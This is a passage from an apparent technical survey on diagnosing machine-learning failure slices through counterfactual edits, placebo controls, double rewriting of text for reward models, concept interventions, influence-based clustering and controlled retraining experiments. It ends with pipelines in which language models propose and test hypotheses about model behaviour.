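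Errors like these weaken any attempt to balance groups by whether patients have a drain. In CheXpert, 23.0 per cent of men and 14.7 per cent of women without a collapsed lung are labelled as having a drain. Suppose the labels miss three drains in ten. Then about 13 per cent of the men and 7 per cent of the women labelled as having no drain would in fact have one. Balancing the groups on the labels would leave that difference in place, and an investigator could mistake its effect for an effect of sex.

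## Changing the feature and watching the errors

Balancing groups of patients cannot fully separate the effect of a chest drain from the effects of whatever accompanies it. An investigator can instead erase the drain from a patient's X-ray and run the detector on both versions. The altered X-ray is a *counterfactual edit*, a changed copy of an input in which, ideally, only the named feature differs. The patient, the scanner and the disease are the same in both versions, so if the detector's output changes, the edit caused it. The cause could be the missing drain or any other change the edit made to the image.

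### Counting answers that flip

The investigator removes the feature from inputs that have it, adds it to inputs that lack it, and runs the model on the original and edited versions of each. The inputs should include some that the model originally got right. If the model got them all wrong, answers can only change from wrong to right, and almost any edit will seem to fix errors.

In an invented example, an investigator uses editing software to add snow to 200 photographs of stop signs that had none. The detector now misses 30 signs it had found and finds 8 it had missed, so its miss rate rises by (30 − 8)/200, or 11 percentage points.

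*McNemar's test*, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 38 answers that flipped. If the edit made no difference on balance, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* flips from right to wrong and *c* from wrong to right, the test computes

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. Here it is 22²/38 = 12.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.0004. With fewer than about 25 flips, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. An approximate 95 per cent interval for the net effect on *n* inputs is

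(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

which runs from about 5 to 17 points.

This result shows that the edit causes misses, but some of them may occur because the software blurred the edges of the sign or left other traces. A *placebo edit* puts the input through the same process without changing the named feature, for example by repainting the same areas with the road and grass that were already there. Suppose the placebo makes 12 right answers wrong and 9 wrong answers right. Its net effect is 1.5 points, with a p-value of about 0.5. Subtracting this effect from the original 11 points gives a best estimate of 9.5 points for the effect of snow.

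To test whether the two edits have different effects, the investigator applies McNemar's test to the snowy and placebo copies of each photograph. The snowy copies have 19 more misses. Since 38 answers flipped after one edit and 21 after the other, the model's answers to the two copies can differ on at most 59 photographs. The statistic is therefore at least 19²/59 = 6.1, and the p-value is at most about 0.013.

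### Deleting the distractor

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) introduced an early tool for testing error hypotheses by rewriting inputs in *Errudite*. They studied BiDAF, a neural network that answers a question by picking out words from a Wikipedia passage. Asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, BiDAF picked John Debney, who had arranged the theme in 1996, instead of Murray Gold. A natural explanation is that BiDAF recognises that the answer should be a person, but other people named in the passage cause it to pick the wrong one. Four of the ten experts in the team's user study proposed a version of this hypothesis.

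Errudite lets a user write a rule that collects every matching example, including those the model got right. BiDAF gave exactly the right answer 80 per cent of the time when the answer was an entity such as a person or a date, and 79 per cent of the time when the passage also contained other entities of the same type, so passages with possible distractors were hardly a failure slice. The paper also reports 88 per cent accuracy when BiDAF picked an entity of the right type, but this comparison is less useful because a correct answer always has the right type, so the condition can only remove errors.

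The team then took the 192 errors in which BiDAF had picked a wrong entity of the right type, and replaced that entity with the symbol "#". BiDAF switched to the right answer in 91 cases and to a different wrong answer in 56, nearly always another entity of the same type. In the other 45 it picked the same place in the passage, although the text there was now meaningless. The team concluded that distractors do seem to confuse BiDAF when it makes a mistake, even though it usually answers correctly when they are present.

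The rewriting test is suggestive but has no control. Deleting the answer a model chose pushes it towards its next choice, which may well be right whatever caused the original mistake. A useful control would be to delete wrong answers that differ in type from the correct answer, such as a date that BiDAF gave for a "who" question. If those errors were corrected just as often, sharing a type with the correct answer would not explain the corrections.

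Errudite, like an attribute search, tests only the causes its users think of. The tool in *iSEA* (2022) therefore suggests error-prone groups automatically as starting points.

### What a random edit achieves

A comparison with random edits can greatly change how a repair looks. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EDIT*, studied a language model that marks exam answers, reasoning through several steps before it gives a mark. They wanted to find the step that led it to a wrong mark. After each step *k*, they read off the probability the model gave to each possible mark and calculated the expected mark. If ε*ₖ* is the distance between the expected mark and the right one, the step changes it by

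Δε*ₖ* = ε*ₖ*₋₁ − ε*ₖ*

and a negative value means that the step moved the model away from the right mark. The method shortlists the steps with the most negative values. It then gives priority to those that depend little on the mark scheme, the student's answer and the earlier reasoning.

A language model rewrites the chosen step, and the grader continues from there four times. The repair counts as a success if at least one continuation reaches the right mark. The team compared this with rewriting a random step from a similar position in the reasoning:

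| Step rewritten | Success, biology | Success, history |
|---|---|---|
| Random step | 30.0% | 16.6% |
| Step chosen by change in expected mark only | 32.7% | 17.1% |
| Step chosen by the full method | 33.5% | 22.0% |

Choosing the step carefully added only 3.5 points in biology and 5.4 in history. The biology data contained about 55,000 wrong attempts, so even the smaller difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is a much weaker result than 33.5 per cent. Without the first row, a reader could take that figure to mean that the suspected step had caused a third of the biology errors.

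Rewriting a random step works so well partly because the rewriter receives the correct mark, with instructions not to reveal it, and can steer the reasoning from almost any step. Having four attempts also helps a lot. If each continuation had an 8.5 per cent chance of reaching the right mark, at least one of four would reach it 30 per cent of the time. The team did not test four continuations from an unedited step, which would have shown how much of the success comes from retrying alone.

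A placebo should resemble the real edit in size and position, and the same tool should make both. In text, it can be a rewording that keeps the meaning. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) pairs edits that break a research paper's logic with changes to formatting and language that leave the logic sound. If an automatic reviewer lowers its score by the same amount after both kinds of edit, it is not reacting to the broken logic.

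An edit can also cause other changes in the system around the model. *A Control Architecture for Training-Free Memory Use* (2026) used arithmetic problems to test the effect of repairing entries in a language model's external memory. When the system retrieved entries again after the repairs, it almost never retrieved the same ones, and the repairs seemed to lower accuracy by 3 points. With the retrieved entries held fixed, the repairs raised accuracy by 1.5 points, while matched edits that corrupted the entries raised it by 0.2 points.

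Of the 105 cases that used an edited entry, only the repaired version was right in 14, and only the corrupted version was right in 8. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.2 for this split. The paper's much smaller p-value of 0.0022 comes from a different, one-sided test.

Some edits change the correct answer, so the investigator has to measure whether the model changes with it. The *EDIT* team altered the mark scheme in ways that let them calculate each new correct mark, then measured

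sensitivity = (change in the model's mark) / (change in the correct mark)

A value of 1 means the grader followed the new rule exactly. The untrained grader averaged 1.00 when the team added two marks to every quality level, but only 0.11 when they doubled the value of every point. It therefore seems to ignore how much each point is worth, at least for this kind of question. These averages leave out answers that the grader gave zero under the new scheme, because doubling zero changes nothing and would make the grader look as if it had ignored the new rule.

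### Rewriting twice

Language models make it easy to edit thousands of texts, but they often change more than the investigator asks for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whichever feature they told it to change. They were studying reward models, which score answers so that developers can train language models to produce high-scoring ones. A reward model is faulty if it favours, say, long answers regardless of quality.

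To measure the problem, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to switch whether it began with a vowel. One misspelt review scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. The typos are a far more plausible reason for the 2-point difference than the opening vowel, but comparing the two scores suggests that the vowel caused it.

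Their solution was to have GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite, so that it began with a vowel again. This version also scored −5.6. Both rewrites had correct spelling, and comparing them gives an effect of zero. For a text *y* that has the feature, the method computes

effect = R(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − R(Re(*y*, 0))

where R is the score, Re(*y*, 0) is a rewrite without the feature and Re(*y*, 1) is a rewrite with it. For a text that lacks the feature, it computes

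effect = R(Re(*y*, 1)) − R(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0))

This works if the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Suppose the feature's true effect on the score is *a*, and the average side effect is *s*₁ when the rewriter adds the feature and *s*₀ when it removes it. The double rewrite then measures

*a* + *s*₁ − *s*₀

Correcting typos affects both directions equally, so its effect cancels out. But if the rewriter adds exclamation marks only when it makes a review positive, their effect remains in the result.

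The method also assumes that the feature and the side effects have separate effects on the score that add up. This assumption easily fails when the score is whether an answer is right or wrong. If correcting the typos makes the texts so easy that a classifier gets them right with or without the feature, no answers will flip, even if the feature caused errors in the original texts. An investigator studying errors should therefore also edit some texts by hand, keeping the typos, and compare the model's confidence as well as its answers.

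In the vowel experiment, the estimate from a single rewrite became more biased as the team added more typos, while the estimate from a double rewrite stayed near zero. They ran a similar test on a sentiment classifier, for which a review's length should matter little. As they selected reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive, the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards, but the double-rewrite one again stayed near zero.

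The correction also matters for real reward models. Comparing long and short answers directly suggested a much stronger preference for length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known "length bias" may come mainly from other properties of long answers. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60, but someone still has to read a sample of the rewrites because there is no correct version to compare them with.

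### Adding and removing a feature

Adding a feature can have a different effect from removing it, so both effects are worth reporting. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain why a reward model prefers one answer to another. A typical explanation is that the preferred answer "uses bullet points or labels for clarity". They test such an explanation by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower the score.

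For one reward model, the best explainer's proposals passed the adding test 65 per cent of the time, the removing test 59 per cent and both tests 48 per cent. GPT-4o's proposals passed both tests 36 per cent of the time. Across three reward models, the trained explainers' proposals passed both tests between 38 and 48 per cent of the time, so most failed at least one.

These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often a meaningless edit would pass the same tests. A numerical score nearly always moves a little after an edit, so a meaningless edit might pass one test about half the time and both about a quarter of the time. The true baseline could be quite different, because the lower-scoring answer often has obvious faults that a capable rewriter may fix while making the edit. He and colleagues did make random edits, but they used them to compare the quality of rewrites. Measuring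 how often those edits moved the score in the predicted direction would provide the baseline.

In one of their examples, the question was "Why can cattle fly?" and the hypothesis was that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer directly before adding context. The lower-scoring answer was muddled and said that cattle had "wings or the ability to fly" but could not fly naturally. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. But this edit also added a clear, correct statement to an answer that lacked one, so the increase may reflect correctness more than directness.

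Removing the feature was a cleaner test. The higher-scoring answer began by saying that cattle cannot fly, and the edit moved that point to the end of the explanation. The score fell from 7.1 to 5.8. This smaller change is better evidence of how the answer's order affects the score, though the edit also reworded a few phrases. When adding and removing a feature give very different results, it makes sense to check what else each edit changed.

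### Generating new inputs

An investigator can also generate inputs from scratch. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for text-to-image models, where writing a new prompt is easy. It lists 758 things, such as "dog", and 437 attributes, such as "jumping", and tests models on each thing alone, then with one attribute, then with two. It generates 25 images per prompt, and another model answers multiple-choice questions about what they show. A prompt counts as a failure slice if fewer than 80 per cent of the answers match it.

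Once a prompt fails, the tool skips all longer versions of it. If "dog" works and "jumping dog" fails, the added attribute probably caused the failure. Skipping longer prompts assumes that adding an attribute never makes the task easier, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is not always true. For example, "a red strawberry" may be easier for a model to draw than "a strawberry". Of two older models tested, Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed on 247,430 of 439,467 prompts and SDXL Turbo failed on 439,942 of 1,040,415.

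By generating inputs, an investigator can compare closely matched cases that a fixed dataset may not contain. For example, a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, often drew a red tomato when the prompt asked for a pink one, but could draw a purple one. Unusual colours in general therefore don't explain the error well, and the investigator can test whether the model also gets pink wrong on other objects.

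The counts are less precise than they look. The judging model's judgements matched people's about 96 per cent of the time on things but only about 85 per cent on attributes. If all its mistakes on attributes were rejections of correct images, even a flawless image model would score below 80 per cent on about one attribute in six, given 25 images per prompt. Some slices will also fall just below the threshold by chance. Generating new images for the suspected slices and having people check a sample would address both problems.

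The prompts also cover only part of what people ask for. They follow a fixed template, contain one main object, and leave out proper names and specific subjects such as the Eiffel Tower. Each combination counts once, so "sitting zebra" has as much weight as a request that thousands of people make every day. The share of failed prompts therefore doesn't estimate how often users see a failure.

A stop-sign detector tested on synthetic photographs might miss signs in generated snow because the snow's texture is unrealistic. The investigator can use the same tool to generate matching scenes without snow and check whether the detector struggles with synthetic images in general. This would not reveal a problem specific to the generated snow, so the investigator also needs some real snowy photographs.

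### Changing the model's concepts

An investigator can also leave the input alone and change what the model computes from it. *CB-SLICE* does this with a concept bottleneck model, whose answer depends only on the concepts it predicts, such as "medium size". Overwriting one predicted concept doesn't change the image or the other concepts, so it introduces no stray changes to the input's texture or spelling.

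The method first asks how much each concept affects the answers on misclassified examples. For concept *i*, it computes

T*ᵢ* = (1 − *ĉᵢ*) · KL(*ŷ* with *cᵢ* = 0 ‖ *ŷ*) + *ĉᵢ* · KL(*ŷ* with *cᵢ* = 1 ‖ *ŷ*)

where *ĉᵢ* is the predicted probability that the concept is present and *ŷ* is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are the same.

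Suppose a bird classifier gives "medium size" a probability of 80 per cent and "waterbird" a probability of 68 per cent. Setting the concept to absent lowers "waterbird" to 20 per cent, and setting it to present raises it to 80 per cent. The two divergences are 0.49 and 0.04, so

T = 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.13

The weights make this score a poor guide to confident mistakes. If the classifier were 99 per cent sure that a small bird was medium-sized, correcting the concept could still change the answer completely, but that correction would have a weight of only 0.01, and T would fall to about 0.008. A more direct test is to set the concept to its true value in every example and count the answers that flip each way.

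The method clusters the misclassified examples by the concepts that score highest. To describe each cluster, it uses the same formula but replaces the answer with slice membership:

E*ᵢ* = (1 − *ĉᵢ*) · KL(P(S) with *cᵢ* = 0 ‖ P(S)) + *ĉᵢ* · KL(P(S) with *cᵢ* = 1 ‖ P(S))

where P(S) is the probability that the example belongs to the slice. The concepts with the highest averages become the slice's keywords. A high E means that changing the concept would move examples out of the cluster, which does not guarantee that it would correct their answers. An investigator who wants a causal claim has to check the effect on the answers separately.

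The paper tested how well the method recovers known slices on four datasets. The table gives the share of the ten most typical images that belonged to the right slice, with both methods applied to the same kind of concept bottleneck model:

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on land or water) | 83% | 62% |
| CelebA (portraits) | 84% | 64% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 91% | 86% |
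| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | 100% | 41% |

CB-SLICE had a considerable advantage, because its list of concepts included the features that defined the known slices, such as the background in Waterbirds.

The concepts can also help locate a fault within the model. In one slice from the digit task, the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and gave a sum of 5 instead of 6. In another, it correctly read both digits as 1 but still gave the wrong sum. Correcting a concept could fix the first error but not the second, because both concepts there were already right.

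CB-SLICE clusters only errors, so a keyword that seems to explain a cluster may not define a failure slice. For example, the model correctly classified about 80 per cent of land birds photographed on water, so the background alone did not determine its mistakes.

All of this depends on the model's architecture. If someone trains a concept bottleneck model to study an ordinary classifier, they learn why the new model makes errors, but the original may make errors for other reasons. Changing one concept at a time can also create impossible combinations, such as a bird that is both small and medium-sized, and the model's response to these means little.

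Ordinary networks have no labelled concepts to overwrite, but researchers can copy internal values from one run to another. In the tasks that *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes, they set part of a language model to the value it would have on a counterfactual input. If the answer changes, that part affects the behaviour under study. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) instead trains a small network to edit the model's internal values so that its answers match those it would give to a changed prompt, and does the same in reverse. The learned edit could produce matching answers through a different internal process from the one the changed prompt triggers. Both approaches start from a pair of inputs, so if the changed prompt differs in tone as well as in the named feature, the internal edit may reproduce the effect of the tone.

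## Tracing a failure to the training data

Editing an X-ray can show that a chest drain changes a detector's answer, but not what in training caused this. The choice of repair usually depends on that cause. Suppose that erasing snow from photographs corrects many of a stop-sign detector's misses. The training set may have contained very few snowy signs. It may have contained many snowy scenes without a stop sign, so the detector learned to associate snow with the absence of one. Or the labellers may have overlooked signs half covered in snow. The same edit could correct the misses in all three cases, but each case needs a different change to the data.

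### Three causes and what each predicts

Eyuboglu and colleagues planted these three kinds of fault when they built the benchmark for Domino. In a *rare slice*, a subclass makes up between 1 and 10 per cent of its class in the training data. It adds so little to the total loss that training can succeed without the model learning it. In a *correlation slice*, the model relies on a property that usually accompanies the label, and fails where the property and the label disagree. In a *noisy label slice*, up to 30 per cent of a subclass is mislabelled, which could happen if people from one country label street signs from another.

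The team also sorted 13 failures from earlier research by likely cause, attributing seven to correlations, five to rare slices and one to noisy labels. For example, melanoma detectors relied on the ink that dermatologists use to mark suspicious lesions, and speech recognition systems did worse for African American speakers, who were scarce in the training recordings.

For a new failure slice, these causes are rival hypotheses, and they predict different things:

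| Suspected cause | Change that should reduce the errors | Another prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Rare cases | Add correctly labelled examples of the slice | Errors keep falling as the number of examples grows |
| Misleading correlation | Make the property equally common in every class | The opposite slice shows the opposite error |
| Wrong test labels | Relabel the test items | The gap shrinks without any retraining |
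| Wrong training labels | Correct the training labels and retrain | More examples with the same labelling mistakes do not help |

A detector that uses drains as a shortcut should miss collapsed lungs without a drain and raise false alarms on patients who have a drain but no collapse. The rarity of undrained collapses alone would not explain those false alarms.

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) found such a pair of opposite errors. They trained a classifier to tell old faces from young ones on portraits in which most old people were men and most young people were women. For each class, they then fitted a flat boundary in CLIP's embedding space between the images the classifier got right and the ones it got wrong. Old women and young men made up 33 per cent of the data but 89 per cent of the images on the error side of these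 boundaries.

Adding X-rays of undrained collapsed lungs to the training set does not show whether the model missed them because they were rare or because it used drains as a shortcut, since the extra X-rays also weaken the correlation between drains and disease. Changing the X-rays without a collapse can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the training set has 1,000 collapsed lungs, 800 of them with a drain, and 1,000 X-rays without a collapse, 200 of them with a drain. The investigator replaces 600 of the undrained X-rays without a collapse with 600 drained ones. Drains are now equally common in both groups, and the collapsed lungs are the same as before. If the model relied on the correlation, it should miss fewer undrained collapses after retraining. If it missed them because it had only 200 to learn from, the swap should make little difference.

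Of the possible causes, wrong test labels are the easiest to check. Suppose a two-class model has a true error rate of 5 per cent everywhere, but a random 20 per cent of the test labels in one slice are wrong. The measured error rate there is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 95 = 23 per cent, and correcting the labels removes the whole 18-point gap. Relabelling should cover apparent successes as well as apparent errors, because correcting labels only on apparent errors can lower the measured error rate but never raise it. If labellers made the same mistakes in the training and test sets, a model that learned those mistakes will look accurate. Relabelling the test items then reveals a hidden gap, and fixing it requires correcting the training labels too.

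Finding that a model fails on things that are rare in its training data is weaker evidence of the cause than changing the data and seeing whether the failures change. Chen and colleagues compared the failures of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a random sample of a million items from its training set. The things and attributes the model drew badly were rarer on average. But rare things may also be harder to draw, and the model also failed on some fairly common ones, such as badminton. The researchers warn that adding more data will not necessarily fix a failure they attribute to scarcity.

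### Clustering errors by training influence

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a slice discovery method that groups errors by their source in the training data. The paper calls a slice coherent if the model gets the examples in it wrong for the same reason, whether or not they look alike.

The direct way to measure how a training example affects a test example is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the loss on the test example changes. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this is usually too expensive. An *influence function* estimates the effect from the model that already exists:

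I(*z*′, *z*) = ∇L(*z*′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

where *z*′ is the training example and *z* the test example. ∇L is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss on an example changes with each of the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves around the trained parameters. A positive value means that training on *z*′ lowers the loss on *z*, and a negative value means that it raises the loss.

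One could describe each test example by the influence of every training example on it, but that list would be as long as the training set. The method, InfEmbed, shortens it by approximating H⁻¹ as Mλ⁻¹Mᵀ, where M has only 100 columns in most of the experiments. Each example then gets the embedding

μ(*z*) = λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(*z*)

and the dot product of two embeddings gives the estimated influence of one example on the other. InfEmbed applies *k*-means to the embeddings of the test examples. For each cluster it also lists the *slice opponents*, the training examples that do the most to raise the cluster's total loss.

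A simplified case shows what the clusters will contain. If only the model's last layer counts and the Hessian is left out, two examples are similar when

(*y* − *p*)ᵀ(*y*′ − *p*′) · *x*ᵀ*x*′

is large, where *x* is the last-layer representation, *y* the true label written as zeros and a one, and *p* the predicted probabilities. Suppose a model that separates stop signs from other signs gives two stop signs only a 10 and a 20 per cent chance of being one. The first factor is 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. If the second sign had received 95 per cent, the factor would be 2 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.09. Two misses therefore attract each other far more strongly than a miss and a success, even when all the photographs look the same.

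This makes the error rate inside a cluster a poor guide to the model's performance on similar inputs. The model under test made 475 errors on AG News, a set of 7,600 short news items. Wang and colleagues asked for 25 clusters, and nine of them held 452 items, of which the model classified only 3 per cent correctly. Those nine clusters contained about 92 per cent of the model's errors.

The clusters can still suggest good hypotheses. In one cluster, the model classified all 45 business stories as world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries. Another cluster held 139 items, most of them labelled "science and technology", and the model classified nearly all of them as business. One of these reported Intel's profits, and the team suspects the labels are wrong. Relabelling a sample of stories about technology companies, including ones where the model's prediction matched the label, would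 test this.

A cluster from ImageNet mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks, which a method that groups images by appearance might well have separated. The four strongest opponents the team displayed all contained a clock hand, which looks somewhat like a thin snake. That resemblance may explain the errors, but this explanation is based on only four images, and nobody retrained the model without them.

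On Domino's benchmark, InfEmbed beat Domino in eight of nine comparisons. For rare slices of natural images, 65 per cent of InfEmbed's top ten images belonged to the planted slice, compared with 40 per cent of Domino's. On SpotCheck, InfEmbed found 91 per cent of the planted slices and PlaneSpot found 85 per cent, but InfEmbed's false discovery rate was 15 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for PlaneSpot. These 2023 scores measure how well a method recovers the affected images, not whether a user would identify the right cause.

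Wang and colleagues came closer to testing that with X-rays that show a person's bone age. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from the mid-puberty age group and left the test images unmarked. As expected, the model failed on test images from that group. About 80 per cent of the worst slice's opponents were training images with the mark. However, all of that group's training images had the mark and no other images did, so we cannot tell from this figure whether the mark or something else about the group was responsible. Training images of the same class would normally help, so it is suspicious that these did harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the user still has to infer which feature of the opponents causes the errors.

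The influence scores are also only estimates. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the standard estimate for a group misses interactions among its members. Removing one of 300 near-identical photographs may change almost nothing because the other 299 remain, but removing all 300 could change a lot. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites work in which practical influence scores tracked something other than the effect of removing an example and retraining. The scores can also depend on chance. In *f-INE* (2025), Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of two examples. One of the two had a high influence when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. A retraining experiment is therefore still needed to test a list of opponents.

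### A retraining experiment with controls

Suppose the hypothesis is that a detector misses snowy stop signs because it had too few of them in training. The investigator adds 500 snowy signs to the training data and retrains. As a control, the investigator adds 500 random stop signs from the same source, labelled by the same people, and retrains with the same settings. Both versions, and the original, are trained five times with different random seeds. The investigator then measures the miss rate on a holdout set, inside and outside the slice. The averages might be:

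| Training data | Missed in snow | Missed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 10% |
| 500 random signs added | 27% | 9% |
| 500 snowy signs added | 17% | 9% |

Adding the snowy signs cut the miss rate in snow by 13 points compared with the original, but 3 of those points came with any 500 extra signs. The effect specific to snowy signs is therefore 10 points in snow and none elsewhere, as the hypothesis predicts. Without the last column, one could not tell whether the snowy signs fixed this weakness or improved the model generally.

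The seeds matter because training twice on the same data can give different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. If the miss rate in snow varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, a comparison of single runs could be off by 8 points. With five runs each, the 95 per cent interval for the 10-point effect is about 6 to 14. This interval covers only the randomness of training, so a small number of snowy test photographs would add uncertainty.

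An average can also hide how much an effect varies between training runs. In an example from Panda and colleagues, removing one training example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in only a tenth of runs. The average effects are equal, but someone who retrains only once will probably see no benefit from the second removal. Reporting each run's result avoids this problem.

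Jain and colleagues' method flagged white cats on grass as hard for a classifier and cats indoors as easy. For each of ten classes, the researchers generated 100 synthetic images from the hard description, 100 from the easy one and 100 from a plain one such as "a photo of a cat", and retrained the classifier's last layer on each set. Images from the hard descriptions improved accuracy on real photographs of that kind more than the plain ones did. Images from the easy descriptions, which served as a control, gave no such advantage on easy photographs, so matching the training images to the test images was not enough to produce a gain. The easy photographs may have left less room for improvement, but the result is still consistent with a shortage of hard examples.

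*HiBug2* also compares adding targeted data with adding random data, and reports larger gains when the new data is picked from the weakest slices. It measures those gains by overall scores, which do not show which slices had fewer errors.

Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *AIA²*, report both worst-group and overall scores. Their method finds slices of a text collection where some labels are unusually scarce and has a language model write new examples to fill the gaps. They compared it with paraphrasing random training examples, averaging over five runs. The score for the worst group, such as tweets about one disaster, was between 0.8 and 4.0 points higher with the targeted method on all five datasets. But on three of the five, the overall score rose by more than the worst group's did, so the targeted examples seem to have improved those models in general more than they repaired a particular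 weakness.

### Repair as evidence

A repair can succeed for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repairs shortcuts with counterfactual edits. It changes each training image until the classifier switches its answer, and a teacher, either a person or another program, checks whether the true class has changed too. For example, if a blond-hair classifier stops answering "blond" when an edit turns a woman into a man whose hair is still blond, the method adds the edited image to the training data with the label "blond" and retrains the classifier.

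The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut. Generic augmentation means adding images altered by the same kind of image generator but without regard to the classifier's answers.

| Task (shortcut) | Original | Generic augmentation | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1% | 54.9% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (copyright tag) | 51.3% | 63.1% | 79.6% |
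| Blond hair (sex) | 72.7% | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Cancer cells (hospital) | 55.3% | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles (size) | 65.9% | 65.9% | 83.9% |

Adding altered images does not by itself explain the gains. Bender and colleagues also tried a teacher that accepted or rejected edits at random, and the classifier did no better than guessing. They conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge, but this control is limited evidence for that, since a random teacher adds many wrong labels, which do harm by themselves.

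The method also improved classifiers trained on data with no planted correlation. The team infers that the feedback removed other, unknown shortcuts. In most experiments, the teacher was a model trained on a larger dataset without the planted correlation, so its feedback could correct many faults at once. A rise in accuracy therefore does not show that the suspected shortcut caused the errors.

The edits provide more specific evidence. In the team's examples, the edits that changed the classifier's answer before the repair altered a follicle's size, while those that changed it afterwards altered the cells inside, as expected if the classifier stopped relying on size after the repair. A count over many follicles would be more convincing than a few pictures.

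*GH-ESD* gives another reason for caution. It applies the same repair procedure to slices from several discovery methods, and its own slices give results comparable to or better than the others'. If different groupings can lead to similar repairs, a successful repair is weak evidence of which grouping describes the fault.

Some repairs improve performance on the slice almost automatically. Kina and Petersen's score correction for the drain shortcut they had planted greatly raised the AUC on images that reversed the training pattern. In those images, only patients without a collapsed lung had drains, so lowering the scores of drained patients would raise the AUC even for a detector that ignored drains. The AUC before the correction, which was far below 0.5, is better evidence of a shortcut. The same correction seems to have gone too far on a classifier built on MedSigLIP, a pretrained image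 model, since the AUC became 0.87 where drains were misleading and only 0.76 where they were helpful.

The same study shows how a failed repair can mislead. Another method, *deep feature reweighting*, retrains only the model's last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. On the reversed images, it reached an average AUC of 0.45 over ten runs, still slightly worse than guessing. Someone who used this result to test the diagnosis would have rejected it, even though it was known to be correct because Kina and Petersen had created the shortcut themselves.

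A repair can also fall short because a slice has several faults. *SafeFix* (2025) describes a portrait classifier with weaknesses on red hair, brown skin and sad expressions. Adding generated images of sad faces reduced the number of weak slices from ten to seven, but sad faces still did worse than average, apparently because of remaining errors related to hair colour. Adding images that combined all three attributes reduced the number to four. The first result shows that fixing sad expressions was not enough, not that they were irrelevant.

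After a failed repair, the investigator can repeat the input edits on the retrained model. If erasing the drain still changes as many answers as before, the repair did not remove the model's reliance on drains, so the diagnosis has not been properly tested. If the edit no longer changes the answers but the model still misses as many undrained collapses, reliance on drains probably did not cause those misses.

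## Letting language models propose and check hypotheses

Finding, testing and repairing even one failure slice takes a person a lot of work, so researchers have begun to give parts of that work to language models. The model under study is often a language model too. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 answered Montreal when asked whether London or Montreal is further north, and answered that somebody moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Both answers are wrong, because London is north of Montreal and Paris is north of Ulaanbaatar. Montreal and Ulaanbaatar have much colder winters, so one hypothesis is that GPT-5 confuses being cold with being in the north.

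A second language model could write several hundred questions to test this. The colder city would be further south in half of them and further north in the other half, with similar differences in latitude. Investigators working with photographs can rarely get such well-matched test items so easily.

The second model could also propose a hundred other explanations and grade the answers. But testing more hypotheses produces more false alarms, and language models describe a weak pattern as fluently as a strong one. The grading model's mistakes can also look like failures of the model under study.

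### Separating the proposer from the checker

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which one language model proposes hypotheses and another tests them. The pipeline looks for differences between two versions of a model, such as before and after further training, rather than for errors.

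Both versions answer the same prompts, which the pipeline groups by subject. It splits each group into a discovery set and a holdout set, and keeps all answers to one prompt in the same set so that near-copies can't appear in both. GPT-5 reads about 20 answers from each version and describes the difference in at most 100 words. A different model, Qwen3-Next, then receives this description with a single prompt and answer from the holdout set, without a label showing which version wrote the answer. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original version.

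The pipeline collects between 80 and 400 scores per hypothesis. A Mann-Whitney test checks whether answers from the original version tend to score higher, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate to 5 per cent. The AUC measures how well the scores separate the two versions.

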